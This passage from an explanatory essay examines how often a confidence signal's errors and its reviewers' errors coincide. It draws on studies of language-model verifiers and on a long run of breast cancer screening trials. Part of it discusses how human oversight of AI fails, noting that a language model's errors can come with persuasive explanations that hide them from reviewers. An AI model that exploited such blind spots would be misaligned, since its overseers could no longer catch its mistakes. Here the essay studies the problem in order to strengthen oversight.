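A second reviewer can reduce shared misses by making fewer errors or by making different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share they both accept is

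p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is Littlewood and Miller's formula with the covariance written as a correlation.

The researchers paired 15 models on five sets of true and false claims. They took each model's verdict either from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" (the text verdict) or from a probe on its activations. With the share of claims accepted held equal, both text verdicts in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, while both probes accepted 9.1%. But the correlation between errors in a pair was 0.25 for text verdicts and 0.28 for probes, a difference that could be chance. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, and their errors were no more independent than those of the text verdicts.

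If a confidence signal's misses and a human reviewer's misses had a correlation of 0.28, the example of 100 errors would contain about 18 shared misses, compared with 12 under independence and 24 in the coinciding version. An operator could reduce the number from 18 to 12 by finding reviewers whose misses were fully independent of the signal's. Reviewers who missed 20 errors instead of 30 would reduce the number to about 13 at the same correlation.

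Choosing a second model from another developer's family helped little. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would learn more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

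Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that needs no reference answers. The operator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the claim sets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text verdicts were false, but this test could prove only 2–11%. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are then consistent.

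### Subtle errors and different tools

The studies above give little information about how noticeable an error is. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and varied how obvious they were. A subtle citation error might slightly change a number quoted from another paper, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. The table gives average detection rates, excluding the two systems that found almost nothing.

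| Planted error | Astrophysics: subtle, clear, blatant | Machine learning: subtle, clear, blatant |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9%, 13%, 24% | 22%, 31%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 59%, 72% | 57%, 70%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 40%, 59% | 55%, 59%, 64% |
| General | 54%, 41%, 69% | 71%, 45%, 81% |

Detection generally fell as errors became subtler, most consistently for citations. General errors were the exception because the subtle ones were mostly small slips such as typos, which are easier to spot than a contradiction between a paper's methods and its results.

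Whether the systems caught an error depended more on its type than on its severity. They caught more of the subtle numerical errors than of the blatant citation errors, probably because a reader can check many numbers within the paper but may have to open another paper to check a citation.

In the audit, two reviewers also missed errors almost independently. One system, Skepthical, had to retrieve the cited papers. The other, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with detailed instructions, ran its own calculations. On astrophysics papers, the correlation between their detections was about 0.04 for both numerical and citation errors. Skepthical caught 80% of the numerical errors and Claude Code 91%, which implies that only about 1 of 45 got past both. Near-independence helped little with citations because each reviewer missed most of the errors. Skepthical caught 47% and Claude Code 27%, so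 an estimated 18 of 45 got past both.

Claude Code could have retrieved the cited papers too, but it never did. An operator who wants reviewers to use outside evidence may have to require it.

### What carries over to human reviewers

These repetition rates do not apply to human reviewers. Language models learn from much the same text, and the HealthBench physicians rejected answers that the models kept repeating. The review method also differs, because Rao and Callison-Burch's language models graded without seeing the first verdict, whereas a human reviewer usually starts from the model's output. In the DeepMind study, seeing the model's reasoning and verdict made people share more of its errors. Testing people without the model's output could therefore understate how many of its errors they would accept in practice.

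People probably also detect fewer errors when the errors are subtler, but the size of the drop may differ. The audit included no human reviewers for comparison, and people get tired or careless in ways that the AI systems don't.

The calculations apply to any reviewer. Deferring uncertain outputs to an expert beats having the expert do everything only if the model is more accurate than the expert on the outputs it keeps. The excess measure could also be computed for people from existing data. Rao and Callison-Burch released the decision models' confidence and the individual raters' scores, so someone could leave out one rater at a time, recompute the labels from the others, and count how often the omitted rater gave JEV's wrong answer. The baseline would be that rater's rate of giving the same answer to similar items. Comparing the results at high and low confidence would show whether people,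 like the language models, repeat JEV's errors most often where JEV is most confident. Some items have only two or three raters, so the recomputed labels would be rough, and the method would still miss mistakes that all the raters shared.

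## Evidence from breast cancer screening, where missed cases surface later

In breast cancer screening, a tumour that radiologists and software both miss may still be found later, if it grows until the woman notices a lump. Doctors call a cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one, and screening programmes count these cases. The count includes errors that nobody caught at the time, whose number capture-recapture methods can only estimate.

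Screening also resembles confidence-triggered review. In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), although only about six in 1,000 women screened have cancer. Radiologists are scarce, so some programmes now use AI software that scores how suspicious each examination looks. A very low score is a confident prediction that the images are normal, and the programme can give those examinations less human review. Here a confident error is a cancer in an examination with a low score, and a reviewer miss is a cancer in an examination that the radiologists cleared.

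### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a scheme they call decision referral. The software scores each examination from 0 to 1, and the operator sets two thresholds. The software classifies examinations that score below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious. A radiologist decides the rest.

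The researchers simulated this on old data from two German screening sites, comprising 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. No images from these sites had been used to develop the software.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software was less accurate than a radiologist overall but more accurate on the examinations where it was confident, which meets the theory section's condition for dividing the work sensibly. It correctly classified 63% of examinations as normal. The software and a radiologist together also found more cancers than the radiologist alone, so the software must have caught some that a single radiologist missed.

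But this test could not contain a cancer that both radiologists and the software had missed, because it included only cancers that screening had found and left out interval cancers. The "87.2%" therefore means that one radiologist found 87.2% of the cancers that two radiologists found together.

### A million Norwegian examinations

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, put the interval cancers back in. They ran a later version of the same company's software on 1,017,208 examinations from 2004 to 2021, which pairs of radiologists had originally read without AI. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 had surfaced within two years. Suppose the software clears the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. The paper's counts then fill in all four cells of the table from the first section:

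| | Radiologists found it | Interval cancer | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not cleared by the software | 5,870 | 1,187 | 7,057 |
| Cleared by the software | 107 | **625** | 732 |

If the model's misses were independent of the human reviewers' misses, about 170 cancers would have been missed by both. The actual number is 3.7 times as high, and the correlation between the misses is about 0.47.

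The overlap also grows with the software's confidence. When it clears the lowest-scoring 90% of examinations, the radiologists also missed 73% of the cancers among them. The share rises to 85% when it clears the lowest-scoring 70% and to 94% when it clears the lowest-scoring half. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern when language models checked the decision model JEV.

An auditor who relied on radiologists to check the examinations the software cleared would underestimate the share of cancers it missed. The software cleared 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found, but 9.4% of all cancers, including those the radiologists missed.

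The radiologists also missed some cancers that the model scored highly. The 3% of examinations with the highest scores contained 344 of the interval cancers, and in 226 of those cases both radiologists had given the images the least suspicious rating.

However, the figure of 625 overstates the number of errors, because some of those tumours may not have existed when the woman was screened.

### Invisible and overlooked cancers

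If a tumour started after the screen, "normal" was the right answer. If it was present but left no trace on the mammogram, "normal" was wrong, but more careful reading would not have helped. If the mammogram showed the tumour, the radiologists overlooked or misjudged it. An operator who wants to know whether more human review would help needs to separate these cases.

Radiologists go back to the earlier images to check whether the cancer was visible. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, reviewed 429 Swedish interval cancers. They judged that 260 (61%) had not been visible, 113 (26%) had shown signs too faint to count as missed, and 56 (13%) had been overlooked or misinterpreted. The first group includes both tumours that were not yet there and tumours that were hidden, because the images look the same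 in either case.

Three smaller reviews made similar distinctions. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 46 Norwegian cancers that followed tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 119 Swiss cases. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) included 12 cases among Australian women followed after their first screen.

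All four then looked at how AI software rated the original images. The "visible" column includes faint signs as well as overlooked cancers, and some counts are calculated from the papers' figures.

| Review | What counts as a success for the software | Visible in retrospect | Not visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | Score in the top tenth | 96 of 169 (57%) | 47 of 260 (18%) |
| Moshina and colleagues | Marked the cancer's location | 15 of 27 (56%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
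| Subelack and colleagues | Score of at least 50 out of 100 | 19 of 37 (51%) | 11 of 82 (13%) |
| Waugh and colleagues | Score in the top tenth | 7 of 9 (78%) | 0 of 3 |

The software did much better on cancers that radiologists could see in retrospect. In the Swiss series, 13.4% of the invisible cases scored at least 50, the same share as in a reference group of women without cancer, so at that threshold the score did not distinguish the two groups. Much of the overlap in the Norwegian table therefore probably comes from images with no detectable sign of cancer.

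Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, but this only partly explains their low scores. In the Swedish series, 67% of all interval cancers scored below the top tenth, as did 43% of the visible ones. Among cancers that radiologists found at screening, the figure was 4 of 67 (6%) in the Australian series, which used a newer version of the same software. So even among visible cancers, the ones radiologists missed were much more likely to get past the software.

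The overlap was smallest for the cancers that reviewers judged plainly overlooked. All 5 of these in the Australian series had the top AI score, as did 7 of the 8 in the tomosynthesis series. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), an American review of 148 cases, reports that software flagged 90% of the examinations with reading errors, though with a looser threshold. Lång and colleagues' results were less favourable, since at least a quarter of the 56 overlooked cancers in their study scored below the top tenth.

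Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict this pattern if faintness made cancers difficult to detect. Faint tumours are hard for both radiologists and software to find. Almost any method finds a conspicuous tumour, so a radiologist who misses one has probably had a lapse of attention or judgement, which doesn't affect the software.

### How firm the categories are

Radiologists who know that a woman developed cancer may see signs they would have missed in ordinary work. Lång and colleagues' reviewers knew that every case was an interval cancer, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated the number of cancers judged overlooked. The Swiss review tried to limit this problem by mixing in 90 normal mammograms and not telling the reviewers where the cancers were. Its reviewers still judged 31% of the cancers potentially missed. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and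 interval cancers* puts the share at 12.9% in a British group. These percentages are hard to compare because the methods and the women screened differed.

A missed cancer may also have been noticed and dismissed. Of the 37 potentially missed Swiss cancers, radiologists had discussed 23 at a conference during the original screening and had further investigated 15 without finding cancer. Another reader pointing out the same spot might not have changed the outcome for these women.

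An image can contain information about a cancer that reviewers class as "invisible". *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 Norwegian interval cancers with the top AI score. The software marked the right place in 93 of them, including 37 that reviewers classed as invisible. But a mammogram shows each breast from two angles, and a mark that is correct in only one view could be luck. Correct marks matched in both views for 14 of 68 cancers with no signs or only non-specific ones, compared with 12 of 25 more visible cancers.

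A high score for the whole examination is weaker evidence that the software found the cancer than a correct mark on the image. In the American review of 148 cases, the software flagged 69% of the examinations with cancers that mammography could not show, but according to UCLA Health's *AI could help improve early detection of interval breast cancers*, it marked the actual cancer only 22% of the time. A radiologist who followed the other marks would have looked in the wrong place. Even in the tomosynthesis series, 7 of the 8 overlooked cancers had the top score, but the software located only 5.

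### Whether shared misses do more harm

Screening offers some evidence on whether shared misses are the most harmful errors. Hovda and colleagues compared the invasive interval cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations with those in the highest-scoring 3%. In the low-scoring group, 39% of the cancers were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking kind, and 19% were triple negative, a type that tends to be aggressive. In the high-scoring group, the figures were 25% and 7%.

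The cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed were more dangerous than those that only the radiologists missed, probably because aggressive tumours grow quickly and many were tiny or absent at the time of the screen. Better reading would not have caught these tumours, but a different imaging method might have caught some, and more frequent screening might have caught others.

Lång and colleagues identified 35 women who had died or had cancer that had spread. Reviewers judged 20 of these cancers (57%) invisible at screening, about the same share as in the whole series. The other 15 were visible but overlooked, and the software had given 8 of them a top score and marked them correctly.

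### Germany: 20 cancers and 204 cancers

The studies above applied software to old images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed a version of decision referral in daily use. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. At least one radiologist used it for 260,739 of the women.

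The software tagged 59% of these women's examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious examinations. The radiologist first read these images without help. If the radiologist judged them normal, an alert showed the suspicious region and prompted a second look.

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal. These are confident errors that people caught. The safety net showed 2,233 alerts, radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. In these cases the software flagged something that a person had at first missed. (The paper states that the cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the second radiologist might have caught some.)

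Both numbers count misses that did not coincide, so they cannot measure the overlap. Finding only 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations might mean that there were few to find, or that radiologists could not see many of them. The Norwegian data suggest there were more than 20. At the interval cancer rates in the lowest-scoring half and lowest-scoring 70% of the Norwegian examinations, roughly 100 to 140 interval cancers would follow this many examinations. Eisemann and colleagues leave the actual number to a later follow-up, which should also show how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct.

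The 204 cancers show that a flag can change a reviewer's mind. In the DeepMind study, people relied too much on the model even when they could see that its confidence was low. Instead of just a number, the German alert showed a location on the image, and it appeared only after the radiologist had reached a verdict.

The "normal" tag may have had the opposite effect. The software also scored examinations that radiologists read without the AI viewer, which allows a comparison:

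| Examinations the software tagged normal | With the AI viewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

With the AI viewer, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. Faster reading could explain the lower detection rate. If so, the tag led radiologists to miss some cancers that the model had also missed and that they would otherwise have caught. But the counts are small, and the difference is borderline significant by a simple test. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use, sometimes after seeing the tag, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

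After adjustment for the radiologists' choices, screening with AI found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it.

### Sweden: one reader instead of two

A randomised trial avoids the problem of radiologists choosing when to use the software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from one such trial, the Swedish MASAI trial. In the AI group, software assigned each examination to either one or two radiologists and marked suspicious places on the images. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

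| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. In *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, ScreenPoint Medical, the software's maker, reports that reading work fell by 44.2%.

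The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not establish a decrease.

Removing the second radiologist from low-scoring examinations does harm only if that radiologist would have caught a cancer that the software scored low and the first radiologist missed. If there had been many such cancers, the number of interval cancers should have risen. But the software's marks also helped radiologists find cancers, which could have offset losses among the low-scoring examinations, and the totals do not separate the two effects.

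Kristina Lång, one of the trial's researchers, told AuntMinnieEurope that the team is running the same software on the control group's images (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). The results would provide another full table like the Norwegian one, based on readings by radiologists who had not seen the AI scores.

The trial also shows that counting interval cancers over two years leaves out slow-growing tumours that everyone missed. The sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have appeared at a later screen, and others might never have caused symptoms.

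### An American clinic: misses after the software has helped

American radiologists usually read mammograms alone. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026), they could see the AI output for every mammogram. The paper is mainly about whether earlier breast surgery or metal clips left by a biopsy make the software less accurate. Its 24,427 examinations included 205 cancers. Radiologists caught 187, and the other 18 were found within a year. The software had marked 172 of the 187 (92%) but only 3 of the 18 (17%).

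Surgery does not explain the 15 unmarked interval cancers, since only 3 of the 18 women had had breast surgery. Another 5 had clips, and 10 had neither. Many of the tumours may have been invisible on the mammograms. MRI scans of high-risk women found 9 of the cancers, but Ambinder and colleagues did not classify the cancers by whether they were visible on the mammogram.

Radiologists missed 15 of the 30 cancers that the software failed to mark. If their errors were independent of the software's, the expected number would be between 2 and 3. But the radiologists could see the software's marks. When a mark led them to a cancer they would otherwise have missed, it no longer counted as a miss, so the remaining misses were mostly cancers that the software had not marked. Good assistance therefore raises the measured overlap, even if the radiologists and the software would have missed quite different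 cancers on their own. Measuring their independence requires verdicts that radiologists reached without help.

Radiologists had correct marks available for the three marked cancers and still did not recall the women. The retrospective reviews may therefore overstate AI's benefit, since they often treat a correct mark as a cancer that AI could have helped to catch. All three examinations had intermediate scores, as did about a third of those without cancer, so such a mark was weak evidence. Even a top score produces many false alarms. In the Australian series, radiologists had cleared 533 women whose examinations had the top score, and only 5 of them had an overlooked interval cancer.

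### Differences from reviewing a language model's work

Eisemann and colleagues' system learned from images labelled using radiology reports, radiologists' annotations and biopsies, and later screens confirmed that the normal images were normal. The system was not trained to win human approval, so the screening results cannot show whether such training makes errors harder to notice.

Humans may influence the software in a weaker way. Screening had found every cancer in Leibig and colleagues' data, so software trained on it had no examples of tumours that both radiologists had missed. This might partly explain why such software gives interval cancers low scores, although invisible tumours would get low scores in any case.

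Another difference is that the software scores an image it did not produce, whereas a language model writes the text that its reviewer reads. The language model's errors can therefore come with persuasive explanations or appear deep inside a long document. The screening software cannot make a tumour less conspicuous or supply a convincing reason to ignore it, and the closest it comes is tagging an image "normal".

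In MASAI at least one radiologist read every examination, and in the German study two did, so the effect of leaving examinations unread can only be estimated. Hovda and colleagues estimated that leaving the lowest-scoring 70% of the Norwegian examinations unread would have lowered sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the German examinations tagged normal, the detection rate would have been 16.7% above the control group's instead of 17.6%, and the recall rate would have been 15% below the control group's instead of 2.5%. The 20 cancers that radiologists caught in those examinations would have been missed. The number of shared misses would not have risen, because radiologists had already missed those cancers when they read the examinations.

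Most errors in a language model's work don't become easier to notice over time, as a growing tumour does, but some eventually cause visible trouble, such as a crashed program or a disputed invoice. An operator could record the confidence signal when each output goes into use and wait for failures. Reviewers could then judge a mix of failed and sound outputs without knowing which had failed, much as the Swiss radiologists did. This would show how many of the confident errors reviewers would have caught, at least among those that cause trouble soon enough for someone to trace them.
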